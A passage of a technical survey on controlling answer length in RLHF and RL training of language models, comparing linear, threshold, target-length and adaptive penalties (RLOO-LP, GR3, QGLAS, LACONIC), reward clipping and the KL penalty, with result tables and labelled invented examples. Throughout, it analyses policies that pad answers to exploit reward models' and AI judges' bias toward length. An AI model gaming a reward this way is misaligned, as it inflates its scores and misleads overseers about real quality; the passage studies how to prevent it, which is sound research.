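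Of the three datasets, the penalty worked only on RLCD. On WebGPT and Stack, the reward did not rise during training. On RLCD, answers from the penalized policy averaged 72 tokens, compared with 94 after standard PPO and 59 from the SFT model. Against standard PPO, the penalized policy won 44% of simulated comparisons and the SFT model won 37%. The penalized policy therefore kept about half of PPO's improvement in win rate with a little over a third of its extra length. This is a reasonable trade-off, especially as the judges may favour longer answers themselves.

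Singhal and colleagues take the failures as further evidence that PPO depends on length to raise the reward. This interpretation fits WebGPT, where length accounted for almost all of the reward gain, better than Stack, where it accounted for about half.

### Why one price does not fit

To cancel a reward model's preference for length, the price per token has to match the slope of reward on length. For a straight-line fit, that slope is

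Cov(R, L) / Var(L) = corr(R, L) · σ / s,

where s is the standard deviation of length. The price of σ/N includes σ but neither the correlation nor s. With WebGPT's correlation of 0.72 and N = 100, the price matches the slope only if s is about 72 tokens. If s is 40, the slope is 0.018σ, and a price of 0.01σ cancels just over half of it.

*ODIN* makes a similar objection, that the covariance between reward and length can keep changing as the policy's answers change. It therefore replaces σ/N with a constant α that developers tune. But a constant can't follow a changing slope either, as an invented example shows:

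| | Score gained per extra token | Net at α = 0.002 | Net at α = 0.004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual question | 0.001 | −0.001 | −0.003 |
| Request for advice, early in training | 0.003 | +0.001 | −0.001 |
| Request for advice, after the policy has learned to write lists | 0.005 | +0.003 | +0.001 |

With α = 0.002, advice gets longer from the start while factual answers shrink, perhaps until they lose something the user needed. With α = 0.004, advice stays short until the policy learns to write lists, which score well, and then advice gets longer too. An α of 0.006 would stop the growth in all three cases, but it would also subtract 0.12 from the reward for each 20-token sentence, however useful.

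The slope of reward against length also varies between real reward models. In the standard PPO runs of Singhal and colleagues, length contributed about 0.80 to the reward gain on WebGPT, where answers grew by 130 tokens, and 0.69 on RLCD, where they grew by only 35. That is roughly 0.006 per token on WebGPT and 0.020 on RLCD, so an α tuned on one dataset would be a poor guess for the other.

*ODIN* tested four values of α with PPO, from 0.00005 to 0.001, and six with ReMax, from 0.000001 to 0.001. Across the ReMax range, 100 extra tokens lowered the reward by between 0.0001 and 0.1. The length penalty raised the Pareto front of score against length with both algorithms, although some of the improvement may come from the extra runs at each value of α.

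The penalty helped less than *ODIN*'s main method, which trains the reward model to leave length out of its score. *ODIN* argues that this is because a linear penalty can remove only a linear correlation. If a reward model's score rises steeply up to 200 tokens and then levels off, a single α may be too small below 200 tokens and too large above that.

Another option is to train with several penalty levels and let users choose between them. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) did this for mathematics, using GRPO, in *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners*. Users select a level by asking for short, medium or long reasoning in the prompt. The method cut token use by about 50% compared with the SFT models, with little or no loss of accuracy. Mathematics is a favourable case for length penalties, because padding doesn't make a wrong answer right and much of the text is worthless. In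 one 1.5-billion-parameter SFT model, repetition accounted for more than 60% of wrong answers, including one that contained the word "wait" 577 times.

### No charge below a threshold

A threshold penalty is zero up to a chosen length and grows with each token beyond it, so it does not push factual answers that are already brief to become shorter. Singhal and colleagues tried versions of this and had the same convergence failures as with their linear penalty.

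They also tried leaving long outputs out of training. Whenever an output was more than 24 tokens longer than N, they replaced it with a random one from the same batch, so the policy was neither rewarded nor penalized for writing past the threshold. Training converged on WebGPT, where the threshold was 124 tokens, but not on Stack or RLCD. The WebGPT answers averaged 127 tokens, compared with 230 under standard PPO, and won 48% of comparisons against it, which is not a statistically significant difference. On that dataset, the method prevented about four-fifths of the growth in length with little or no measured loss in quality.

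A threshold worked better in a task with a more objective reward. Wu, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *RLPF*, trained a small Gemini model to read a list of 50 books, places or films that someone had rated and summarize that person's tastes. A larger, frozen Gemini model then read only the summary and guessed the person's next choice from four options. A correct guess earned 1 and a wrong one 0, so the feedback came from an AI model but could be checked against a known answer. The length term was

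min(0.0001, 0.003 × (N − L)).

The cap of 0.0001 is so low that shortening a summary already below the target barely raises the reward. Above the target, each extra token lowers the reward by 0.003, so 100 extra tokens raise the expected reward only if they increase the chance of a correct guess by more than 30 percentage points. Wu and colleagues set each target to the average length of the untrained model's summaries.

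| | Amazon Books | Google Local | MovieLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target length in tokens | 358 | 242 | 268 |
| Average length before training | 349 | 260 | 272 |
| Average length after training | 267 | 133 | 198 |
| Correct guesses before training | 66.4% | 48.3% | 60.7% |
| Correct guesses after training | 70.9% | 56.0% | 71.9% |

The summaries ended up 70 to 109 tokens below their targets, although the length term added almost no reward for going that far below. One likely reason is that lengths vary, so the average has to fall well below the target before most summaries stay under it. The untrained model also used unnecessary tokens. For example, one of its printed summaries contains the same passage twice.

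When Wu and colleagues varied the target length on MovieLens, longer summaries generally led to better predictions but lower ratings from an AI judge, whose instructions called for concise summaries. In this case the extra length carried useful information, which would not have been clear from the judge's ratings alone.

Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains*, used thresholds with a reward model that scores open-ended answers from −5 to 5. Their models think before they answer, and without a penalty the answers grew quickly while the thinking stayed about the same length. They added two penalties and gave each a weight of 2:

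- **Answer length:** There is no charge up to 1,024 tokens. From there to 4,096 tokens, the penalty is 0.00025 times the length of the whole answer, and beyond that it stays at 1.
- **Answer length minus thinking length:** There is no charge until the answer is 512 tokens longer than the thinking. The penalty then rises evenly to 1 at a difference of 2,048 tokens and stays there.

The answer-length penalty jumps at token 1,025, which lowers the reward by about 0.5 after weighting because the penalty then applies to the whole answer. Each token after that lowers the reward by 0.0005. The policy can reduce the other penalty by thinking longer instead of answering more briefly. While that penalty is rising, each extra thinking token raises the reward by about 0.0013.

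One run with both penalties included mathematics and science questions as well as open-ended prompts. On the open-ended prompts, thinking and answers grew together, and answers ended up shorter than without the penalties. When Zeng and colleagues trained on open-ended prompts alone, both lengths rose sharply after about 50 steps despite the penalties, and they stopped the run at around step 150. The limits on the penalties may be part of the reason. The two penalties together can subtract at most 4 points, while the reward model's scores span 10, and once an answer has reached both limits, making it longer adds no further penalty.

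### Rewarding answers near a reference length

A target-length reward discourages answers that are too short as well as ones that are too long. The length-only reward of Singhal and colleagues, 1 − |L/N − 1|, had this property, with a sharp peak at N. Chang, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *How2Everything*, replaced the peak with a plateau:

length reward = 1 if |L/N − 1| ≤ 0.2, and exp(−5 × (|L/N − 1| − 0.2) / 0.8) otherwise.

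Any answer between 0.8 and 1.2 times the reference length gets the full reward. Outside that range the reward falls quickly, to 0.42 at 1.34 times the reference length, 0.13 at 1.53 times and less than 0.01 at double. The reward changes fastest at the edge of the range and hardly at all far from it, so slightly shortening an answer that is three times too long barely raises its reward. This formula therefore works best when the policy starts near the right length.

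N is different for every prompt, so it can suit prompts that need answers of different lengths. But each prompt then needs a reference of sensible length, which ordinary chat prompts usually lack. Chang and colleagues got their references by extracting 351,000 sets of how-to instructions from web pages. Their task gives a model a goal, a list of resources and a number of steps, and asks for one concise sentence per step.

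The main reward came from How2Judge, an 8-billion-parameter model trained to imitate GPT-5's judgments. It compares the steps with the reference and checks for a critical failure, such as a missing step that would prevent the reader from reaching the goal. On 200 examples, it agreed with the majority of three human annotators 80.5% of the time. The total reward was 1 for having no critical failure, plus 1 for correct formatting, plus the length reward. Going from 1.2 to 1.53 times the reference length lowers the length reward by 0.87, so it increases the expected total only if it raises the chance of passing the judge by more than 87 percentage points.

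Chang and colleagues trained with GRPO and measured the share of answers to 7,000 held-out tasks that had no critical failure. They label the runs without the length reward as preliminary.

| | Score | Average tokens | Length relative to reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, with length reward | 43.5 | 98 | 1.01 |
| Qwen3-4B, without | 54.4 | 130 | 1.34 |
| Qwen3-8B, with length reward | 48.6 | 97 | 1.00 |
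| Qwen3-8B, without | 67.0 | 149 | 1.53 |

Before this training, the 4B model scored 30.3 and the 8B model 38.5. The length reward kept answers almost exactly at the reference length, but the 8B model gained 10 points with it, compared with 28 without it.

### Inflated score or lost content

The 18-point gap between the 8B runs may have arisen because the judge overrated longer answers, or because the length reward kept the model from including details that make instructions work. Chang and colleagues favour the first explanation and describe the larger gains as consistent with length gaming.

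On the same benchmark, GPT-5 scored 68.0 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 64.3. It's hard to believe that 1,000 training steps really made an 8-billion-parameter model as good at this task as GPT-5.

Chang and colleagues also found direct evidence that the judging favours length. In early experiments, making a procedure wordier while trying not to add information could raise its score. They fitted a regression to the outputs of seven models, controlling for topic, number of steps and number of resources. Each extra percentage point of length relative to the reference multiplied the odds of passing by 1.015.

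By that figure, going from 1.00 to 1.53 times the reference, an increase of 53 percentage points, multiplies the odds by 1.015⁵³, or 2.2. That would raise a score of 48.6% (odds of 0.95) to roughly 67.6% (odds of 2.08), and the actual score was 67.0%. For the 4B model, the same calculation gives 55.7%, and the actual score was 54.4%. The length difference alone can account for the whole gap, and there is little sign that the unrestricted policies learned anything else that the restricted ones didn't.

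But the regression can't show whether the judge was right to prefer the longer answers. Common failures include missing times, temperatures and quantities, which take tokens to add. One printed recipe for glazed nuts fails because it leaves out the cooking times and doesn't say when to take the lid off the slow cooker, so a longer version with those details would deserve its higher score.

Still, the references average only 97 tokens, and GPT-4.1 rated 96.6% of them as reasonable ways to reach the goal. So nearly every task has a good answer of about the reference length, though a small model may have trouble finding it.

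Chang and colleagues used GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to rescore the policies trained with the length reward. The 8B model gained 8.8 points with GPT-5 and 8.0 with Gemini, compared with 10.1 with How2Judge, so most of the improvement at constant length remains with the other judges. They did not report the same check for the runs without the length reward, whose scores are most in doubt. Even that check might not be conclusive, since other AI judges can share the bias.

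A better test would be to shorten each 149-token answer to about 97 tokens while keeping every quantity, time and warning, then score it again. If the score fell to about 49, the judge had been rewarding the extra words. If it stayed near 67, the score had come from the added content, and the length reward had kept the 8B model from learning to include it. Padding the 97-token answers to 149 tokens without adding information would show how many points extra length adds by itself.

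People could also check both sets of answers for critical failures without knowing which run produced each answer. Chang and colleagues paid three annotators a total of $3,600 to label 200 examples, so a study of a few hundred answers would be affordable.

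## Penalties that adapt during training

A fixed length penalty works well only if one per-token weight, or one target length, suits every prompt throughout training. Four methods from 2025 and 2026 instead set the penalty based on the policy's current answers. RLOO-LP, GR3 and QGLAS compare each answer with others to the same prompt, while LACONIC raises or lowers the penalty's weight as the average length changes.

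The evidence for RLOO-LP and LACONIC comes from training on mathematics, where a program can check the final answer. GR3 was tested on mathematics, programming and chat, and QGLAS only on open-ended prompts.

### Penalizing only correct answers

A penalty on every answer encourages a model to give up early on problems it can't solve, because a short wrong answer costs less than a long one. Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, therefore penalized only correct answers. Later papers call the method RLOO-LP, for RLOO with a length penalty. Its reward is

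1 − α σ((L − m) / s) for a correct answer, and 0 for a wrong one,

where L is the answer's length, σ is the logistic function, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the lengths of correct answers to the same prompt. With α = 0.2, a correct answer of average length earns 0.90. One that is a standard deviation longer earns 0.85, and one that is a standard deviation shorter earns 0.95. A correct answer always earns more than 0.80, however long it is, so it always beats a wrong one.

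Arora and Zanette trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B for 100 steps on 3,200 problems. With α = 0.1, answers on MATH-500 shrank from about 4,000 to 2,800 tokens, and accuracy fell by about 1%. With α = 0.2, answers on AIME 2024 shrank from about 14,000 to 9,000 tokens, and accuracy fell by 2%. Compared with a model trained without a penalty, the α = 0.2 model used 77% fewer tokens on grade-school problems but only 22% fewer on the harder AIME problems.

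The method needs unnormalized advantages, because dividing by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO does, can cancel α. Suppose all the answers to a prompt are correct and their rewards are spread evenly between 1 − α and 1. The shortest answer's reward is then α/2 above the mean, and the standard deviation is α/√12. Its normalized advantage is therefore √3, or about 1.73, whether α is 0.05 or 0.4. When Arora and Zanette normalized the advantages, length and accuracy both fell sharply.

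Two related methods weaken the penalty on hard problems. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) calculates a separate length advantage among the correct answers and multiplies it by the share of all answers that are correct. If 2 of 16 answers are correct, length counts for an eighth as much as when all 16 are. ALP scales a per-token length penalty by the same share. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota, 2026) compares ALP with RLOO-LP.

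Dividing by s can also over-penalize small length differences on easy problems, where a confident policy writes answers of almost the same length. If s is 5 tokens, an answer 10 tokens over the average receives the same penalty as one 4,000 tokens over when s is 2,000. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) saw this pattern in a 1.5-billion-parameter model in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*. After 800 steps of RLOO-LP with α = 0.2, the model scored 60.5% on MATH-500 with 1,265 tokens, compared with 87.2% and 5,788 tokens under ordinary GRPO. On the much harder AIME 2024, it matched GRPO's accuracy and still used 10,412 tokens.

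Li and colleagues blame the division by s, but their runs used GRPO's standard advantages, which Arora and Zanette had warned against. An α of 0.01 cut MATH-500 answers to 1,349 tokens, almost as short as with an α 20 times larger. This is consistent with normalization having cancelled α.

### Four answers under three penalties

RLOO-LP needs a reward that marks each answer right or wrong. A reward model for chat gives graded scores, so there is no obvious score above which the length penalty should apply.

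In this invented example, the policy writes four answers to a request for advice, and a reward model scores their quality from 0 to 1. The last four columns show each answer's advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, not divided by the standard deviation. Training reinforces answers with positive advantages and discourages the others.

| | Quality | Tokens | Quality only | Additive penalty | GR3 | QGLAS |
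|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 900 | +0.20 | −0.30 | +0.01 | +0.20 |
| B | 0.70 | 400 | +0.10 | +0.10 | +0.08 | +0.22 |
| C | 0.55 | 200 | −0.05 | +0.15 | +0.03 | −0.05 |
| D | 0.35 | 100 | −0.25 | +0.05 | −0.12 | −0.25 |

The additive penalty subtracts 0.001 per token. The rewards become −0.10, 0.30, 0.35 and 0.25, with an average of 0.20. Training now discourages A, the best answer, and reinforces D, the worst. D scores 0.45 lower than A on quality, but it is 800 tokens shorter, so its penalty is 0.80 smaller.

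A smaller penalty would do less damage. D outranks A only when the penalty exceeds 0.00056 per token, and a penalty of 0.0002 would leave all four signs unchanged. But in a group whose quality scores were five times closer together, a penalty of 0.0002 would produce the same signs as 0.001 does here, so a fixed penalty can't suit both groups.

### Multiplying by a length factor

Li and colleagues' own method, group relative reward rescaling (GR3), multiplies the reward by a factor that shrinks with length:

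shaped reward = R / (1 + αL / L̄),

where R is the original reward and L̄ is the average length of the group. The table uses α = 1/3, so an answer of average length keeps 75% of its reward and one twice that long keeps 60%. D keeps 92%, but 92% of 0.35 is still only 0.32, so training discourages it. A keeps 57% of its 0.80 and stays just above the group's average.

To see the difference from an additive penalty, let S be a length score that is higher for shorter answers, with bars marking group averages. Relative to the group's average, the two kinds of shaped reward are

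- **R + kS:** (R − R̄) + k(S − S̄)
- **R × S:** S̄(R − R̄) + R(S − S̄) − Cov(R, S)

The additive version gives length the same weight k for every answer, while the multiplicative version weights it by R, so a poor answer gains little by being short.

Multiplication removes the shortcut of writing short, bad answers only when those answers have a reward of 0, which is a narrower result than Li and colleagues argue for. Other poor answers can still outscore better ones if α is large enough. In the table, D would overtake A at any α above 0.77.

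They therefore calibrate α at the start of training. They choose the largest α for which an answer with the group's highest reward and average length has an advantage of at least 0 in at least 99.9% of groups. This condition doesn't protect excellent answers that are longer than average, such as A.

In one paper's direct comparison, additive shaping quickly shortened answers and lowered the task reward at every weight tested, while the reward kept rising with multiplicative shaping. The paper also reports that an additive rule from the Kimi k1.5 model, which penalizes long answers whether they are correct or wrong, made training collapse.

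When rewards are 0 or 1, though, multiplying the reward by a length penalty is equivalent to penalizing only correct answers, because a wrong answer has no reward to reduce. Any advantage of GR3 over RLOO-LP in mathematics must therefore come from another difference, such as measuring length against the average instead of the standard deviation.

The two approaches do differ in preference-based training. Li and colleagues turned GR3's factor into an additive penalty that applied only to answers scoring above a threshold. At every threshold they tried, the policy trained with this penalty earned less reward than one trained with ordinary GRPO, and its answers became shorter than the starting model's. GR3 matched GRPO's reward. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the sudden change in reward at the threshold.

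The table gives GR3's benchmark scores, with average token counts in brackets. The chat results are for Qwen3-8B with a learned reward model, and the others are for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B with checkable answers.

| | Before training | GRPO | GR3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard (chat) | 77.2 (1,171) | 90.6 (2,343) | 92.8 (1,178) |
| AlpacaEval (chat) | 50.2 (778) | 53.5 (1,670) | 55.8 (765) |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 52.4 (13,213) | 57.1 (11,079) | 60.1 (7,923) |
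| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 92.1 (3,994) | 92.1 (5,006) | 94.0 (1,764) |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 37.7 (11,496) | 42.4 (10,956) | 41.6 (7,504) |

In chat, GRPO roughly doubled the length of answers, while GR3 kept them about as long as before and scored slightly higher. The AlpacaEval scores are length-controlled, but the Arena-Hard scores are not, so a judge biased toward long answers would have favoured GRPO there.

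Calibration gave an α of 0.33 for mathematics and programming but only 0.00133 for chat, which would change each advantage in the group of four by less than 0.002. Such a small value probably works because Li and colleagues first pass the chat scores through a sigmoid that compares each answer with a reference answer. Once the policy clearly beats the reference, almost every reward is close to 1, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation magnifies the small differences that remain, including those due to length. This would also explain why chat answers grew at first and then shrank.

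Multiplication also makes the reward's zero point matter, although preference data can't determine it. Adding 1 to all four quality scores changes GR3's advantages to −0.19, +0.06, +0.11 and +0.03. Training would then discourage A and reinforce D, just as under the additive penalty. The problem is worse when rewards are negative, because a longer response's smaller factor brings its reward closer to 0, which favours length.

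### Leaving the sign to quality

In the table, GR3 reinforces C even though C's quality is below average. Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, measured how often GR3 reverses the sign of an advantage in this way. They applied GR3 with α = 0.3 to stored groups of answers scored by a reward model and two kinds of AI judge. On average, GR3 reversed 11.73% of advantages with graded scores, but only 0.30% after they converted the same scores to pass or fail.

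They also set every reversed advantage to 0 during training to test whether the sign reversals do harm. Ordinary GR3 kept 75.5% of the quality gain from training on quality alone. The correction raised this to 86.8% at about the same response length. Sign reversals therefore seem to account for almost half of the quality gain that GR3 lost.

Their own method, quality-gated length advantage shaping (QGLAS), prevents reversals by bringing in length only after it has computed the advantages:

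1. Compute each answer's advantage from quality alone.
2. Keep only the answers with positive advantages. This is the gate, and the average length of these answers is the reference length, L_ref.
3. Give each of these answers that is shorter than L_ref a score h = min((L_ref − L) / L_ref, 0.5) / 0.5. The score reaches its maximum of 1 when the answer is half the reference length. Every other answer has h = 0.
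4. Add w × h to the advantage, where w is the same for the whole group.

The bonus is never negative and only goes to answers that already have positive advantages, so it can't change a sign.

The strength w depends on how far apart the quality scores are. Let G be the highest score minus the 25th percentile, and g the gap between the best and worst answers that pass the gate. Then

w = G × [0.3 + 0.3 × (1 − g/G)],

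with g/G capped at 1. Brevity counts most when the good answers are about equally good. (If the training algorithm divides advantages by their standard deviation, QGLAS divides w by it too.)

In the group of four, A and B pass the gate, so the reference length is 650 tokens. B is 38% shorter than that, so its h is 0.77. G is 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30 and g is 0.10, so w is 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.15, and B's bonus is 0.12. B ends up slightly ahead of A, but A keeps its full advantage, and C and D gain nothing from being short.

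Weng and colleagues trained two models on 13,000 open-ended prompts covering instruction following, writing and decision support. They compared QGLAS with GR3 and with group relative length control (GRLC), an NVIDIA method that adds length terms to the reward. Scores are averages over three benchmarks, and token counts include the models' thinking.

| | Qwen3-4B score | Tokens | GLM-4.7-Flash score | Tokens |
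|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.5 | 3,792 | 43.0 | 6,571 |
| Quality only | 32.0 | 4,207 | 60.3 | 7,199 |
| GR3 | 29.2 | 2,824 | 55.1 | 4,780 |
| GRLC | 29.1 | 2,877 | 54.8 | 4,935 |
| QGLAS | 32.3 | 2,845 | 60.0 | 4,904 |

At about the same length, QGLAS kept nearly all of the quality gain on both models. It beat GR3 by 2.0 to 4.1 points in each of three repeated runs on Qwen3-4B. But when set to cut length by 46% instead of 32%, it kept only 74% of the gain.

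Using the same w for every group preserved all signs, but the policy kept only 82% of the quality gain. Removing the gate, so that poor answers could also receive a bonus for brevity, lowered this to 75%.

### A budget with a changing price

Developers often know what average length they can afford but not which penalty will produce it. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LACONIC*, let them set a budget of B tokens and adjust the penalty's weight automatically. The reward is

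r − α × max(L − B, 0) / B,

so answers within the budget cost nothing. After each batch, the weight changes according to how far the average length L̄ is from the budget:

α ← α + η(L̄/B − 1).

With B = 2,000 and a step size η of 0.01, an average of 3,000 tokens raises α by 0.005, and an average of 1,800 lowers it by 0.001. If α falls to 0, its minimum, training is the same as ordinary GRPO.

The max function prevents the penalty from rewarding answers for going further below the budget, as the textbook method for this kind of constrained problem would. When Liu and colleagues tried the textbook method on a small mathematics model, accuracy during training fell from 40% to 8%, with answers of fewer than 10 tokens. The model recovered after the weight adjusted.

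Long correct answers score higher than short wrong ones as long as α stays below B/(L_max − B), where L_max is the longest answer training allows. With a budget B of 2,000 tokens and an L_max of 4,000, α must stay below 1. At α = 1, a correct answer of 4,000 tokens would score 1 − 1 = 0, the same as a short wrong answer.

Liu and colleagues trained DeepScaleR-1.5B, a small reasoning model, and tested it on four mathematics benchmarks.

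| | Average accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 51.1% | 5,176 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 48.4% | 3,484 |
| Fixed α = 0.001, B = 1,000 | 46.8% | 3,396 |
| Fixed α = 0.01, B = 1,000 | 45.6% | 2,897 |
| Fixed α = 0.05, B = 1,000 | 41.5% | 1,528 |
| LACONIC, B = 1,000 | 47.1% | 1,643 |
| LACONIC, B = 2,000 | 50.3% | 2,462 |

At around 1,600 tokens, accuracy was 5.5 points higher with the adjustable weight than with the fixed weight of 0.05. This is good evidence for adapting the weight, since the rest of the setup was the same. Without the penalty, GRPO still shortened answers by a third, probably because training capped them at about 4,000 tokens. The tests allowed 32,000, which helps explain why average lengths there exceeded the budget.

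LACONIC is still an additive penalty, and its ceiling assumes rewards of 0 or 1. In the group of four, with a budget of 400 tokens, D would outrank A once α exceeded 0.36.

### With a noisy reward model

In mathematics, a positive advantage almost always means the answer is correct, but with a reward model it may come from padding. Suppose A's last 500 tokens are padding and its score should be 0.50 instead of 0.80. QGLAS would still give A an advantage of +0.20, because it takes the sign from the inflated score. The additive penalty, which discourages A, would be right in this case. Reversing the sign of an advantage is a mistake when the scores are accurate, but it is sometimes necessary to correct a strong length bias.

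Weng and colleagues acknowledge that QGLAS assumes a sound quality reward. Their experiments barely tested that assumption, since training on quality alone lengthened answers by only about 10%. In Li and colleagues' chat experiments with the same reward model, answers roughly doubled in length. GR3 has therefore been tested harder on length control, but QGLAS has better results for preserving quality.

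Random errors in the scores are less of a problem than a consistent bias. If two answers score almost the same, the reward model's ranking is close to a guess, so ranking them by length instead does little harm. QGLAS reverses rankings mostly in such cases. With the learned reward model, it reversed the order of 12% of pairs in the fifth with the smallest advantage gaps and none in the fifth with the largest.

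LACONIC's feedback could be useful in chat because it doesn't depend on knowing how strongly length affects the reward model's scores. If answers grow because lists score well, the penalty weight rises until the average length returns to the budget or the weight reaches its ceiling. But Liu and colleagues trained only on mathematics, and their tests outside mathematics covered general knowledge and logic, not chat. They also note that a single average budget may not suit every prompt. A chat developer would need a new way to set the ceiling.

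### Using these penalties with PPO

None of the four papers tested its method with a learned critic. Arora and Zanette used PPO's clipped update but replaced the critic with RLOO's leave-one-out average. The other three used GRPO or a closely related algorithm.

LACONIC would be the easiest to move to ordinary PPO, since it needs only the average length of a batch. RLOO-LP and GR3 need several answers to each prompt, whereas PPO can work with one. Their rewards also depend on the lengths of the other answers, which aren't in the critic's input, so part of the reward would be noise that the critic can't predict.

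A changing penalty would also repeatedly make the critic outdated, even if it was pretrained. Each time LACONIC raises the penalty weight α, the critic overestimates the value of answers that exceed the budget. When λ is below 1, these overestimates work against the penalty until the critic adjusts. Small steps in α should keep this effect small.

QGLAS would need the most redesign because it relies on every token in an answer having the same advantage, whereas PPO can give some tokens positive advantages and others negative ones. Adding the bonus to every token could turn some negative advantages positive. Adding it to the final reward instead would let the critic and GAE spread it over the tokens, but wouldn't guarantee that each advantage kept its sign. Even without a critic, the bonuses would raise the average advantage, and whitening, which subtracts that average, could turn a small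 positive advantage negative.

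## Clipping, rescaling and the KL penalty

Some methods for shortening answers limit the reward an answer can receive, or how far the policy can move from the SFT model, without measuring length. They shorten answers only to the extent that the policy was getting higher reward by writing longer ones.

### What two extra points are worth

Suppose padding raises an answer's score by 2 points. The table shows how much this increases the reward at three starting scores, with and without transforming it. The reference answer's score, r_ref, is 0.

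| Reward | −5 → −3 | −1 → 1 | 3 → 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score r | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| Clipping to [−c, c], c = 2 | 0 | +2 | 0 |
| Scaling, (r − μ)/s, s = 2 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Log-sigmoid, log σ(r − r_ref) | +1.96 | +1.00 | +0.04 |
| PAR, σ(r − r_ref) | +0.04 | +0.46 | +0.04 |

Clipping replaces scores above c with c and scores below −c with −c. Padding therefore raises the score by the full amount between the two limits and by nothing beyond them. Scaling subtracts a running mean μ, which only removes a constant, and divides by a running standard deviation s. The division reduces the gain from padding by the same factor at every score.

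The last two transformations compare the answer with a reference answer to the same prompt. Preference data don't determine the zero point of the scores, so the reference is used to set where the curve flattens. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal et al., 2024) derives the log-sigmoid version by defining a good answer as one that beats the reference. In the paper's example, one answer beats the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9%. With β = 1, training on raw scores multiplies the odds of the second answer over the first by 10, compared with 1.01 for the transformed scores. A reward model can hardly distinguish two such answers, so most of that factor of 10 would come from noise or from flaws in the model.

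*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduces Preference as Reward (PAR). PAR uses the plain sigmoid, averaged over several reference answers, so the reward is the reward model's estimate of the probability that the policy's answer beats a reference. Padding raises this reward most when the answer is about as good as the reference, which is where training starts. PAR therefore leaves the early incentive to pad in place but weakens the incentive to keep padding.

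None of these formulas distinguishes points gained by padding from points gained by better content. If the answer whose score rose from 3 to 5 had gained those 2 points by correcting a factual error, PAR would still raise its reward by only 0.04.

### Scaling as a stronger KL penalty

Scaling the reward doesn't change which answers score higher, but it changes the size of the scores relative to the KL penalty. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Bias Substitution* that multiplying the reward by a constant has the same effect on the best policy as dividing β by that constant, so halving every score is equivalent to doubling β.

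In 2023, Singhal and colleagues scaled the rewards in one set of runs and raised the KL coefficient β from 0.04 to 0.12 in another. Training did not converge with larger values of β. The table gives the average response length in tokens, with the win rate against standard PPO in brackets.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 100 (42%) | 203 (42%) | 59 (37%) |
| Standard PPO | 230 (50%) | 257 (50%) | 94 (50%) |
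| Reward scaling | 128 (49%) | 249 (46%) | 82 (41%) |
| β = 0.12 | 120 (45%) | 250 (45%) | 97 (43%) |

On WebGPT, scaling prevented almost four-fifths of the growth in length, and the one-point drop in win rate was not statistically significant. It did worse on the other two datasets. On Stack, it shortened answers by 8 tokens but lost half of PPO's gain over the SFT model, and on RLCD it shortened them by 12 tokens but lost 9 of the 13 points PPO had gained. The stronger KL penalty lowered quality on all three datasets and did not shorten answers on RLCD.

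The two remedies affected length similarly on WebGPT and Stack, as expected if s was well above 1. If s was below 1, scaling would have weakened the KL penalty, and something else would have to explain the shorter answers.

### What the KL penalty charges for

Training sums the KL penalty over the tokens of an answer, so it seems to penalize length. *Distill Where the Student Goes* (2026) notes that a summed penalty has an effective strength of β times the length, which can favour short outputs, and recommends averaging over tokens instead. If each token's log-probability were on average 0.1 higher under the policy than under the SFT model, 100 extra tokens would reduce the reward by 4 points at β = 0.4, but by only 0.4 points at β = 0.04.

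A token adds nothing to the KL penalty if the policy and the SFT model give it the same probability. Extra sentences in the SFT model's usual style therefore add almost nothing to the penalty. Continuing where the SFT model would probably have stopped adds more.

Suppose an SFT model has a 50% chance of stopping after each sentence, so its answers average two sentences. Suppose also that each further sentence adds 0.12 to the score, which is about the WebGPT slope of 0.006 per token for 20 tokens. A policy that never stops incurs a KL penalty of β × log 2 at the end of each sentence. The penalty is 0.03 at β = 0.04 and 0.08 at β = 0.12. Both are less than the 0.12 gained, so the best policy writes until it reaches the length cap. The penalty keeps the best policy from doing this only when β exceeds 0.17. The best policy then averages 11 sentences at β = 0.2, 3.9 at 0.3 and 2.6 at 0.6.

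The change is less abrupt in practice, because rewards from real reward models don't keep rising at the same rate and training stops long before the optimum. Still, the example shows why a modest increase in β may have little effect on one dataset and a large effect on another.

The KL penalty also resists shortening. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026) trained models with a length penalty and measured how often they used the shorter of two equivalent constructions. Without a KL penalty, every run with a positive length penalty produced the shorter form every time. With a KL penalty, the shift toward the shorter form was more gradual. A developer who wants answers shorter than the SFT model's therefore has to counteract both the KL penalty and the reward model.

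### Why quality goes with the length

If one answer scores 0.3 points higher than another, the optimal policy multiplies its odds against the other by exp(0.3/β), which is about 1,800 at β = 0.04 and 12 at β = 0.12. The factor is the same whether the higher score came from a correct fact or a redundant paragraph.

The KL penalty may even limit gains in quality more than increases in length. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) analyses a similar per-token penalty in reasoning models, where the reward depends only on the final answer. Changing many tokens incurs a large total penalty, so training favours changing only the few that state the answer. Stopping later also requires changing only a few tokens, while a clearer explanation might differ from the SFT model's at dozens. This could explain why a stronger KL penalty on RLCD reduced the win rate without changing the length, though one dataset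 is weak evidence.

### ODIN's search for good settings

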